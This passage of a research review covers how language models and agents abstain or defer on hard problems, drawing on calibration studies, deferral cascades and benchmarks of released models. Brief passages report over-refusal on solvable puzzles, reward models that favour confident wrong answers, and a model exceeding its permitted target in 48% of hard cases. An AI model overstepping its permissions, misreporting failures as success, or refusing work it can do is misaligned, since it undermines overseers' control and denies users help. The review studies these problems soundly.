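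A reward model can affect abstention during training, where it replaces rule-based rewards if there is no answer key. Suppose it gives right answers 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, and the developer sets the reward for "I don't know" at 0.5. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%. But if wrong solutions to hard problems look more convincing and score 0.6, even a wrong answer gets a higher reward than abstaining. Training would then teach the model to answer every hard problem, including those it can never solve.

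A reward model can also affect abstention after training, when its score decides whether the system gives an answer, samples another one or stops.

### Choosing the best answer and deciding whether to give it

In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N answers and gives the user the one with the highest score. Suppose three answers to an Olympiad problem score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and their true chances of being right are 10%, 4% and 1%. The scores rank the answers correctly, so the system picks the best one, but that answer still has a 90% chance of being wrong.

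Many reward models learn only from comparisons. Annotators pick the better of two responses, and training fits scores r so that the probability of preferring response a to response b is

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons learns only from the difference between two responses' scores. Adding 5 to every score for one question leaves those differences unchanged, so the data cannot show which score means "good enough". *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) found that median scores varied widely across 100 prompts, even with a single model. To correct for this, it compares each response with the top 1% of responses to the same prompt. This helps a system decide when to stop sampling, but if the model can't solve a problem, its top 1% of responses are wrong too.

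Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let annotators reject every response. The reward model's score is then the log odds that an annotator would choose the response rather than reject them all, so a score above zero means the response is acceptable. They tested this on a small model that continued film reviews, using a sentiment classifier in place of the annotators.

Even with a meaningful zero, the number of unacceptable responses that the reward model approved rose from 104 with one sample per prompt to 210 with the best of 32. Sampling more answers caused more mistakes because each extra bad response was another one the model could overrate. If a reward model overrates 5% of wrong answers, independently of each other, the chance that it overrates at least one of 32 wrong answers is 81%.

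Rho and Lee therefore raised the threshold from 0.26 for four samples to 0.75 for 32. Checking the best response after 16 samples and again after 32 reduced the false approvals to 63, with little loss of average quality. They set the thresholds using hard prompts but used the reward model itself to identify those prompts, so a reward model that overrates answers to hard questions would miss some of the prompts that matter most.

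### Process reward models on contest problems

Developers often read a process reward model's score as the probability that a partial solution will lead to a right answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested this reading in *Know What You Don't Know*. For each problem, they had a language model write eight solutions. After each step of each solution, they had the same model complete it eight times from that point. If two of the eight completions were right, the partial solution's estimated success rate was 25%.

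They then compared these rates with scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading small process reward model. The problems came from MATH-500, a sample of MATH, and the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, which had 60 problems in total. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after a correction fitted on 500 other MATH problems.

| Model writing the solutions | Accuracy on AIME, one attempt | ECE on MATH-500 | ECE on AIME |
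|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.24 → 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 0.24 → 0.15 | 0.28 → 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9% | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.40 → 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9% | 0.10 → 0.09 | 0.35 → 0.10 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 8% | 0.13 → 0.09 | 0.48 → 0.08 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 14% | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.51 → 0.07 |

Before the fitted correction, the error was larger on AIME than on MATH-500 for every model except the smallest. It grew most for R1-Qwen-7B, the most accurate of the six on AIME. Overestimates made up at least 96% of the squared error on AIME, compared with 71 to 92% on MATH-500. One cause is that the reward model gives a promising first step the same score whether or not the model that wrote it can finish the solution.

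The correction uses quantile regression, which predicts a range of plausible success rates instead of a single one. Park and colleagues retrained a small part of the reward model to predict the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. If the prediction for quantile β is r and the measured success rate is p, the training loss is β(p − r) when r is too low and (1 − β)(r − p) when it is too high. For the 10th percentile, the loss penalizes overestimates nine times as heavily as equal underestimates, so the true rate should exceed the prediction about 90% of the time. The table uses the 50th percentile. Simpler methods, which adjust all scores by the same rule, often failed on AIME.

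Low errors on AIME are easy to achieve when a model solves almost none of the problems. Llama-3.2-1B solved 0.4% of them, so a reward model that always predicted zero would have an error of about 0.004, almost the same as the error after correction. When the study gave every confidence band equal weight, however few predictions it contained, the corrected error on AIME was still between 0.13 and 0.40. High scores are rare on hard problems, but they matter most for abstention because a system would give those answers rather than abstain.

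### How many attempts a problem needs

Park and colleagues used the corrected scores to decide how many answers to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. To have a probability C of at least one right answer, the system needs

n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. The table shows the number needed for a 99% target.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts needed |
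|---|---|
| 80% | 3 |
| 30% | 13 |
| 5% | 90 |
| 1% | 459 |

Suppose the reward model gives a problem a score of 0.8, but the true success rate is 30%. The system stops after three attempts, and the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, instead of the 99% that a score of 0.8 implies. The formula also assumes that the reward model identifies a right answer when there is one.

In the experiment, the system could make up to 64 attempts per problem. With the original scores, it made about one on both test sets, so it gained almost nothing over a single answer. With the corrected 10th percentile, it used 23 to 64% of the maximum on MATH-500 and came within about 2 percentage points of the accuracy of always making all 64. On AIME it used 91 to 100% of the maximum, so the corrected scores identified these problems as hard.

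The same formula could be used to decide when to abstain. With at most 64 attempts, a 99% target can't be met if each attempt has less than about a 7% chance of success. Park and colleagues used all 64 attempts on such problems. They mention saying "I don't know" or passing the problem to a stronger model as alternatives, but did not test either.

### A second correction, and where it failed

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) uses conditional optimal transport, which learns to turn one probability distribution into another. The method turns a reward model's scores into a distribution of success rates that depends on the reward model's activations. Its percentiles always stay in order, whereas quantile regression predicts each percentile separately and can put the 60th below the 50th. Developers can also get any percentile without retraining.

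Ma and colleagues fitted the correction on MATH problems and tested it on AIME with three process reward models. The table shows ECE averaged over the same six language models. The MATH figures include problems used for fitting.

| Reward model | MATH, before → after | AIME, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.66 → 0.32 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 0.25 → 0.14 | 0.66 → 0.44 |
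| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.17 → 0.12 | 0.35 → 0.47 |

For Math-Shepherd, the correction reduced the error on the easier problems but increased it on the harder ones. A developer who checked only the MATH results would have missed the increase. For ReasonEval, the error rose on both sets when Qwen2.5-7B wrote the solutions, which the average does not show.

Ma and colleagues say that the correction can't recover useful estimates when a reward model's original signal is unreliable, and that it is sensitive to differences between the fitting and test problems. Success rates near zero are also hard to measure. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts will fail all eight completions 66% of the time, which makes a hard problem look impossible.

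Their version of quantile regression had an average error of 0.48 on AIME with the Qwen reward model, far above the 0.07 in Park and colleagues' study. But the figures for the uncorrected scores also differ between the two studies (0.66 and 0.38), so the results don't show which method is better.

### Finding errors in harder solutions

A process reward model can also support abstention by finding a faulty step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,400 solutions and had experts mark the first error, if any, in each. It scored reward models by F1, here the harmonic mean of how often a model finds the first error in a faulty solution and how often it accepts a correct one. The table adds a later result from *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) for the reward model that Park and colleagues used.

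| Reward model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |

The Skywork result directly tests whether a cutoff chosen on easy problems works on hard ones. To separate good steps from bad, Zheng and colleagues used the score cutoff that worked best on GSM8K. The Skywork model did slightly better on GSM8K than the PRM800K model, which learned from human labels on MATH problems, but less than half as well as that model on Omni-MATH. The experiment doesn't show how much a new cutoff would improve the Omni-MATH result.

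Most of the PRM800K model's decline came from missed errors. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that the model found the first error in 53.1% of faulty GSM8K solutions but only 29.8% of faulty Omni-MATH ones. The share of correct solutions it accepted fell much less, from 95.3% to 86.1%. Harder problems also have longer solutions, so there are more steps where the error could be.

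A correct final answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning on hard problems than on easy ones. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K, compared with 51.8% on the harder Omni-MATH. Park and colleagues' success rates count only final answers, so even a score perfectly calibrated to them would not show whether a proof is sound.

### Why ranking can still work

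*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* provides the best evidence that reward models remain useful on harder problems. It trained reward models on MATH problems from levels 1 to 3 and used them on levels 4 and 5. For each problem, it sampled many solutions and chose the answer by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. This beat an unweighted vote, and the paper reports a larger advantage on the harder levels.

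The reward models also helped in training, though less. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 12.2% of the hard problems after fine-tuning on easy ones. Reinforcement learning on easy problems, using only their final answers, raised this to 14.1%. Adding hard problems without answers, along with the process reward model's scores, raised it to 14.9%. With different training data and a different algorithm, adding the hard problems lowered accuracy on them from 16.0% to 10.7%.

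The researchers found similar benefits in programming. They trained a reward model on introductory problems and used it to choose among 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model. The share of fully correct programs rose from 3.3% to 10.7% on interview problems and from 0% to 3% on competition problems. Because 97 of the 100 programs chosen for competition problems were still wrong, a system that relied on this ranking would have needed another way to decide when to abstain.

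A reward model can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated, because ranking compares answers to the same problem. If the model adds 0.5 to the score of every solution to a hard problem, their order stays the same. But a threshold compares scores across problems, so the extra 0.5 can put a bad answer to a hard problem above a good answer to an easier one.

Park and colleagues' results show that a better-calibrated reward model can be worse at picking answers. The Qwen reward model was badly overconfident, yet using it to choose the best of 64 answers raised R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 76% to 86%. They describe ReasonEval as somewhat better calibrated before any correction, but using it the same way lowered accuracy to 63%. They therefore used the corrected scores to set the number of attempts and the original scores to pick the answer.

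### Preference reward models and expressions of uncertainty

Preference reward models, which learn what people like, can also fail on unfamiliar data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies strong models trained on preference labels from weaker ones. The strong models appeared successful on their training dataset but failed to transfer to other preference datasets. Limiting how far training moved their internal representations improved transfer. These tests changed the source of the preferences rather than the difficulty of the questions.

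These reward models also tend to penalise uncertainty, which is a more direct problem for abstention. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements that stressed certainty 0.82, and statements that expressed doubt −1.86. The human preference data had a similar bias against expressions of doubt, which suggests that reward models learn the bias from this data.

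*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that the bias persists in newer reward models. The researchers tested five on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, although a good reward model should prefer the hedged one. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

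Fein and colleagues reduced the bias against hedging without retraining. They took the difference between a reward model's average activations on hedged and direct answers, and removed that component from the activations before the model computed its score. Afterwards, the reward models scored direct answers higher on questions where they had ranked the options correctly, and hedged answers higher where they had not. The models therefore contained some information about their own reliability, which the bias had hidden. Average accuracy on a broad test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

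A related correction, for answers labelled with low, medium or high confidence, raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. The drop apparently occurred because the correction removed useful information along with the bias. At half strength, it did no harm to the second model.

A hedged answer still contains an answer, so these experiments don't show how the reward models would score a bare "I don't know". If they scored it below a wrong answer, training a model with them would discourage it from abstaining, however unlikely it was to answer correctly. Fein and colleagues also chose test sets on which reward models do reasonably well, which ruled out GPQA. The experiments therefore don't show whether the corrected models would favour caution on problems that hard.

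## Handing hard problems to a person or a stronger model

Deferral can still get the user an answer, but its value depends on how good the person or stronger model is and what asking costs. In a long task, the system must also decide when to ask, because help that comes after an irreversible mistake may be useless.

### The cost of asking

Suppose that a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses L and abstaining scores 0, as in Chow's rule. Let p be the model's chance of being right, q the recipient's chance and c a fixed cost of asking. Answering then earns p − L(1 − p) on average, and deferring earns q − L(1 − q) − c. Deferring beats answering when

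p < q − c/(1 + L),

and it beats abstaining when q exceeds (L + c)/(1 + L). If L is 4 and c is 0.5, the recipient must be more than 10 percentage points likelier than the model to be right, and must also have more than a 90% chance of being right. The table applies this to three invented problems.

| Problem | Model's chance | Recipient's chance | Answer | Defer | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
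| Grade school | 95% | 99% | **+0.75** | +0.45 | 0 |
| School contest | 60% | 95% | −1.00 | **+0.25** | 0 |
| Olympiad | 10% | 30% | −3.50 | −3.00 | **0** |

Difficulty affects abstention only through p, but it affects deferral through both p and q, because recipients also do worse on hard problems. A system that defers whenever its own confidence is low would request help on the Olympiad problem even though the help is not worth having. A person's reliability can also change with tiredness, so *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) bases the decision to defer partly on the expert's recent results.

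The recipient may even be worse than the model. *System Switch* (2026) tests fast decision models that pass their least confident decisions to a slower reasoning model. For one trained model, passing decisions to a weaker reasoner never raised accuracy. It did less harm than passing on the same number at random, so the model's confidence was informative.

Deferral can also raise overall accuracy when the model cannot identify which questions it can answer. For example, if a model that is right 40% of the time passes a random half of its questions to a recipient who is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy rises to 65%. Overall accuracy after deferral is therefore a poor measure of how well a model abstains. A comparison with random deferral at the same rate is more informative, as are the model's results on the questions it kept.

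### Cascades

A cascade sends each question to a cheap model first, then to a more expensive one if the cheap model's confidence is too low. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) notes that few studies have tested cascades under a shift in the data. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of grading students' work, a cascade of Claude models cost 76% less than always using the large model. A cascade of Gemini models graded worse than the large model alone because the small model's confidence was uninformative.

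*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests a cheap model, JEV, that judges which of two responses is better and hands the pair to GPT-6 Astra when its confidence is low. JEV handed over 25% of pairs on RewardBench, a general set of comparisons, and 65% on JudgeBench, a harder set where the judge often has to work out the right answer. On JudgeBench, JEV alone was 12 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra, and handing over pairs closed 94% of that gap. Deferral therefore rose with difficulty, but the sample used to choose the confidence threshold included pairs from both sets, so the result doesn't show whether a threshold chosen only on easier pairs would work on harder ones.

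For two new sets of comparisons, the researchers chose new thresholds using 100 labelled pairs from each. The cascade then matched GPT-6's accuracy, but it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost. JEV's confidence was also worse at detecting its own errors when the wrong response was written more elaborately (AUROC 0.76) than when the styles matched (0.84).

#### Reinforced Hesitation

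A model trained to abstain can use "I don't know" as the signal to pass a question on. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested this with Reinforced Hesitation, their version of the three-way reward. They trained six copies of Qwen3-1.7B, each with a different penalty for wrong answers, on 80,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles. A third of the puzzles were hard, with more deeply nested statements.

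| Penalty | Abstained on easy puzzles | Abstained on hard puzzles | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost never | almost never | 84% |
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | about 10% | over 95% | over 99% |
| 20 | almost always | almost always | – |

At moderate penalties, the models learned to abstain mainly on the hard puzzles, which Bottman and Oblomkov's models hardly did. But the training and test puzzles had the same mix of difficulty, so the experiment does not show what would happen on harder ones. The models may also have learned to abstain on puzzles that needed long responses, rather than on those they were unsure about. Before training, 90% of responses to hard puzzles hit a limit of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 25% for easy ones. The penalty for exceeding the limit was one and a half times the penalty for a wrong answer, and the prompt included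 an instruction to abstain if the model could not finish in time.

The cascade started with the model trained at a penalty of 10 and moved through those trained at 5, 2, 1 and 0 until one of them answered. It got 88.1% of the puzzles right and 11.5% wrong, using 2.2 queries per puzzle on average. The zero-penalty model alone got about 85% right with one query per puzzle, so the cascade gained about 3 points by using roughly twice as many queries.

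The five models were the same size, so each model that received a puzzle was less cautious than the one before but not clearly more capable. The first model gave wrong answers to fewer than 1% of the puzzles, so nearly all the cascade's errors were on puzzles that this model had declined. If a wrong answer loses 4 points, the cascade scores 0.88 − 4 × 0.115 = 0.42 per puzzle. The first model alone would score at least 0.56, so abstaining would have been better than passing the puzzles on.

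Mohamadi and colleagues also asked the same model again whenever it abstained. With up to 64 attempts, the model trained at a penalty of 1 went from 77.5% right to 92.5%, while its wrong answers rose from 3% to 7% and its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. About four in five of the added answers were right, so many of the original abstentions were on puzzles the model could solve. A cascade with a strong recipient would have hidden this over-refusal, because the recipient would have solved those puzzles anyway.

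The researchers say repeated asking needs 16 to 64 queries to match the cascade's accuracy. These figures appear to be the maximum number of attempts per puzzle. Since the model answered 80.5% of puzzles on the first attempt, it would average at most about four queries per puzzle with a limit of 16.

### Stopping partway through a solution

A model can also start on a problem and give up if its solution is going badly. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for when to stop. After each token, the system estimates V, the probability that the final answer will be right given the problem and the text so far. It stops when V falls below r, the value of the fallback. For example, suppose right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and the fallback is a stronger model that is right 70% of the time. If asking that model carries a penalty of 0.2, then r is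 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

With an exact V, the rule never does worse on average than finishing every solution, or than deciding once before the first token. But it can stop too early. Suppose r is 0.3, V has dropped to 0.25, and the next step will show whether the approach works. Stopping now gives a reward of 0.3. Taking one more step and then deciding gives an average reward of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475, if the extra computation carries no penalty.

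Davidov and colleagues trained a small neural network on the model's activations to estimate V. They labelled every position in each completed solution by whether the final answer was right. They tested two models on GSM8K and on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The table shows accuracy on OlympiadBench when each method declined 90% of the problems.

| Model | Answering everything | Best method deciding before starting | Best method deciding after 100 tokens | Deciding at every token |
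|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

The rule made Phi-3-mini more accurate on the problems it answered, but the model gave fewer right answers overall, about 6 per hundred problems compared with 16 when it answered everything. The rule is worth using if a capable person or model takes the other 90 problems, and less so if nobody does.

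#### From grade school to competition problems

Davidov and colleagues then trained the small network on GSM8K alone and tested it on OlympiadBench. At every abstention rate, it did almost as well as a network trained on OlympiadBench and better than all the other methods. The two sets differ mainly in difficulty, since both contain mathematics problems with checkable answers. The result is therefore good evidence that a signal learned on easy problems can still separate right from wrong solutions on much harder ones. It applies to abstention as much as to deferral, because the signal does not depend on which person or model receives the problem.

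The researchers also chose the thresholds on GSM8K, using problems kept out of training. It is less clear whether the model declined the intended share of competition problems at these thresholds. Thresholds produced the intended abstention rate to within 1.2 percentage points on average, but the researchers checked this on new problems from the same dataset. The estimates of V were also miscalibrated to some extent in every setting, which matters if a developer sets r from the recipient's actual value.

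Solution length may explain part of the network's success, because wrong solutions tend to be longer and a longer solution gives the estimate more chances to fall below the threshold. The network was also separate from the model, so the result does not show that a model trained to say "I don't know" on easy problems would say it on hard ones.

### Agents that ask for help

An agent, a system that takes a series of actions, can hand over single steps instead of whole tasks. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small language model worked on simulated household tasks, and a larger one took over any step on which the small model was too uncertain. The small model, Qwen3-80B, completed 68% of the tasks alone, and the larger one, GPT-5.2, completed 78%. Together they completed 81% under the best of three uncertainty measures. They completed 77% when GPT-5.2 took over steps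 at random, so most of the gain over Qwen3-80B alone did not depend on using uncertainty to choose the steps.

Asking for help also changes the later steps of a task. Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold on tasks that the small model did alone. Once the large model took some of the steps, the small model faced different situations and its uncertainty scores shifted. This had little effect on the number of requests here, but it is a source of error that does not arise with single questions.

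#### Asking too late

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gave an early example of bad timing. Its agent played CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far right during training, so the agent learned to run right and ignore the coin. In the test, the coin could be anywhere, and an expert agent trained under those conditions was available to help.

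Rules based on the agent's uncertainty improved its results, but the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random did significantly better, probably because some requests came early enough. A detector of unusual observations did about as well as random asking.

Rules trained in the test environment did far better than all of these, and better than the expert playing alone. One rule, given the game screen, asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Another, given only the agent's internal representation, asked less often when the coin was present and seemed to respond to ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent did not represent the coin at all, so no confidence rule based on its internal state could respond to it. The test changed the coin's position, not the difficulty,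 but a hard problem could cause the same kind of failure if the model does not detect the feature that makes it hard.

#### Easy training levels and harder tests

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended this to 19 environments in a benchmark called YRC-Bench. Agents trained without an expert but had access to one during testing. Eleven environments were video games with easy levels for training and hard ones for testing, and three were grid puzzles, mostly with larger grids in testing. The other five were robot-arm tasks with unfamiliar objects in testing, which is a domain shift.

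Each step the expert takes reduces the agent's reward by αR̄, where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step and α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 1, an agent that always asks ends up with a net reward of about zero. The benchmark averages results over several values of α, so a rule for when to ask must do well under both small and large penalties.

Danesh and colleagues chose thresholds without the expert or the test levels by simulating the test on the training levels. A half-trained copy of the agent stood in for the novice, and the fully trained agent stood in for the expert. This still required a rough idea of how badly the agent would do in the real test. Methods that used the simulation came first in 14 of the 19 environments, and choosing thresholds under the true test conditions instead usually helped little.

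Poor thresholds were therefore not the rules' main weakness. Replacing the rules with ones trained under the test conditions, with the expert present, substantially improved results in 10 environments. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking the expert at random, with a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated rules in several.

In three environments, rules based on confidence or on detecting unusual observations came close to the informed rules. One was Climber, a game in which the agent had trained only on easy levels, so a rule for asking for help can carry over to harder levels. But in the robot-arm tasks, even the weakest informed rule scored 14 to 40% higher than the best alternative.

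In 15 environments, informed rules worked better with the raw observations than with only the agent's internal information. This suggests that agents trained to act alone do not learn a usable signal of their own limits. Davidov and colleagues' result suggests that language models, which learn from much broader data, do learn such a signal, so the failures of game-playing agents may not apply to them.

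#### A trained "uncertain" response

*CLOSER* (2026) compares two versions of a robot that looks for an object and must decide whether what it sees is the right one. One version defers when its confidence is below a fixed threshold chosen on the original scenes. The other was trained to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The table shows how often each deferred when the robot lacked enough evidence to decide.

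| Test scenes | Fixed threshold | Trained "uncertain" response |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the threshold | 81.4% | 84.6% |
| Different collection | 63.7% | 82.1% |
| Hard rendered scenes | 46.8% | 79.2% |

The trained response held up much better, so a learned habit of deferring can be more robust than a fixed threshold. But the cases that called for deferral lacked visual evidence that a closer look could supply, so they resemble questions with missing information more than problems that are too hard to solve.

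## How released models behave on questions they cannot answer

Most developers disclose little about their training data, so tests of released models can show how they behave on hard questions but not why. If a model guesses at an Olympiad problem, its abstention training may have failed to carry over from easier questions, or it may have had no such training. A few open models, such as Tülu 3 and OLMo, are exceptions because their developers publish the versions saved at each stage of training.

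### Questions with no answer

Kirichenko and colleagues ran 20 models on AbstentionBench and measured how often each one abstained when it should have. The rates varied widely between datasets, from close to perfect on a set of well-known open questions to close to zero on a set of medical questions with missing details.

Larger models did hardly any better. The versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average abstention rates. Models that were more accurate on answerable questions abstained more on grade-school problems with missing information, but less on questions about events after their training data ended.

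Training models to reason at length made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention dropped by 24% on average. It also dropped on mathematics and science questions, which reasoning training focuses on. When one of the reasoning models, s1.1, had more room to reason, its accuracy rose while its abstention stayed flat or fell. Its reasoning often expressed doubt before it gave a definite answer, so at least some of the failure lay in how it got from its reasoning to its answer.

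In Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences mostly increased abstention, except on questions with missing context. The final stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct math answers and compliance with checkable instructions, then reduced abstention. Shi and colleagues saw the same effect in their own training runs.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not describe current ones. Pan and colleagues used AbstentionBench in 2026, but on small models they had trained to abstain. The scoring is also imprecise, because a small language model judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. AbstentionBench has no group of questions that are merely too hard, so a model could do badly on it and still decline the Olympiad problem.

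### Guessing at unknown facts

More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge by a firm that compares models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies 3,000 questions, which each model answers once, in its own words and without tools. The firm measures guessing with what it calls the hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

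Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%, and its selective risk is 20/80, or 25%. The table shows the hallucination rates of four leading models in October and November 2026.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
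| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

The Gemini figures are from the test's results page, the Claude figure is from the firm's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and the GPT figure is from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest rate of the four even though only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly, so knowing more facts does not stop a model from guessing at the rest. Different effort settings may account for part of the gap.

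A low hallucination rate doesn't prove good judgement. If a model declines a question it would have answered correctly, the question counts as not attempted and the rate goes down. In an earlier set of results, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that could get a low rate by declining almost every question.

The test's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, helps to separate caution from ignorance. If N is the net score and h the hallucination rate as a fraction, the percentage of right answers is

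(N + 100h) / (1 + h).

Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 48. The other figures below follow from these scores and the hallucination rates, with rounding.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 65% |
| Wrong | 5% | 17% |
| Declined or partly answered | 37% | 17% |
| Points per 100 questions if a wrong answer loses 1 | 54 | 48 |
| Points per 100 questions if a wrong answer loses 4 | 40 | −4 |

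Claude Opus 5.5 gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but the two models score similarly when each wrong answer loses 1 point. If each wrong answer lost 4 points, as in the earlier examples of Chow's rule, Gemini 4 Carbon would keep most of its score, while Claude Opus 5.5 would do slightly better by declining every question.

Guessing can also change sharply from one model to the next. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a guessing rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. Accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, so the newer model did not reduce its guessing just by declining questions it could answer. The 51% is not directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%, which comes from version 1.1, because that version dropped questions that had become too easy.

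All these figures concern missing facts, so a model that admits not knowing an obscure date might still write a confident false proof.

### Very hard mathematics and science

Accuracy on the hardest science tests reveals little about abstention. Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and CritPt v2, a set of research-level physics problems. On both, a model gets credit only if its first answer is right, so it scores the same whether it gives a confident wrong answer or admits that it cannot solve the problem.

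Tests of agents may even discourage them from admitting failure. In AA-Briefcase, the firm's test of long office projects, an agent can abandon a task if it concludes the task is impossible, but the agent is instructed in the prompt not to use this option "to escape difficulty." An agent that follows this instruction will keep working on a task that is possible but far beyond its ability, so the rate of abandoned tasks can't show whether it recognises its limits.

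OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a different kind of failure on difficult or impossible tasks, in which the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. Without the safeguards used in the released product, GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a clear improvement, but a model that stays within its permissions can still present a wrong result as a success.

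### Permission to say "I don't know"

Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's abstention rate far more than changing the questions would. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three models on PopQA, a set of answerable factual questions, including many about obscure subjects. They first gave the models no special instructions, then told them to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

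With the instruction, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 97% to 29%, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's fell from nearly 100% to 70%, and Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of the questions. The researchers then made the models guess at the questions they had declined, which showed that GPT-5 mini had avoided 88% of its errors but withheld 53% of its right answers. For Gemini, the figures were 47% and 16%.

Without the instruction, GPT-5 mini answered almost every PopQA question and got nearly half of them right. A developer who saw only its 29% coverage with the instruction might wrongly conclude that PopQA was far too hard for it.

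### True/false and multiple-choice questions

Abstention also depends on the type of question. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) added "Unknown" as an option to questions that all had answers. The true/false questions, which asked whether a conclusion followed from given facts, came from FLD, a set of computer-generated logic problems, and FOLIO, a set written by people. The four-option questions covered science, medicine, general knowledge and logic.

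On average, the three main models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the true/false questions, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. On the four-option questions, no model chose "Unknown" more than 7.4% of the time on any dataset, and accuracy fell by about 1 point. The table compares FLD with LogiQA, the four-option set closest to it in subject. Its accuracy figures are for the original questions, before the researchers added "Unknown".

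| Model | FLD accuracy | FLD "Unknown" rate | LogiQA accuracy | LogiQA "Unknown" rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78% | 42% | 73% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 62% | 69% | 51% | 6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 77% | 39% | 70% | 7% |

Difficulty can't explain why GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" about 12 times as often on FLD as on LogiQA. A random guess is right half the time on FLD's true/false questions and a quarter of the time on LogiQA's four-option ones. After correcting for guessing, the model could answer about 24% of the FLD questions and 34% of the LogiQA ones, so FLD was only somewhat harder for it.

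Changing the option labels or the word "Unknown" had little effect on how often the models abstained. When the researchers relabelled the true/false options as A, B and C, the abstention rate changed by less than 2 points on average. When they replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose that word nearly as often. One response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

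#### Mistaken verdicts

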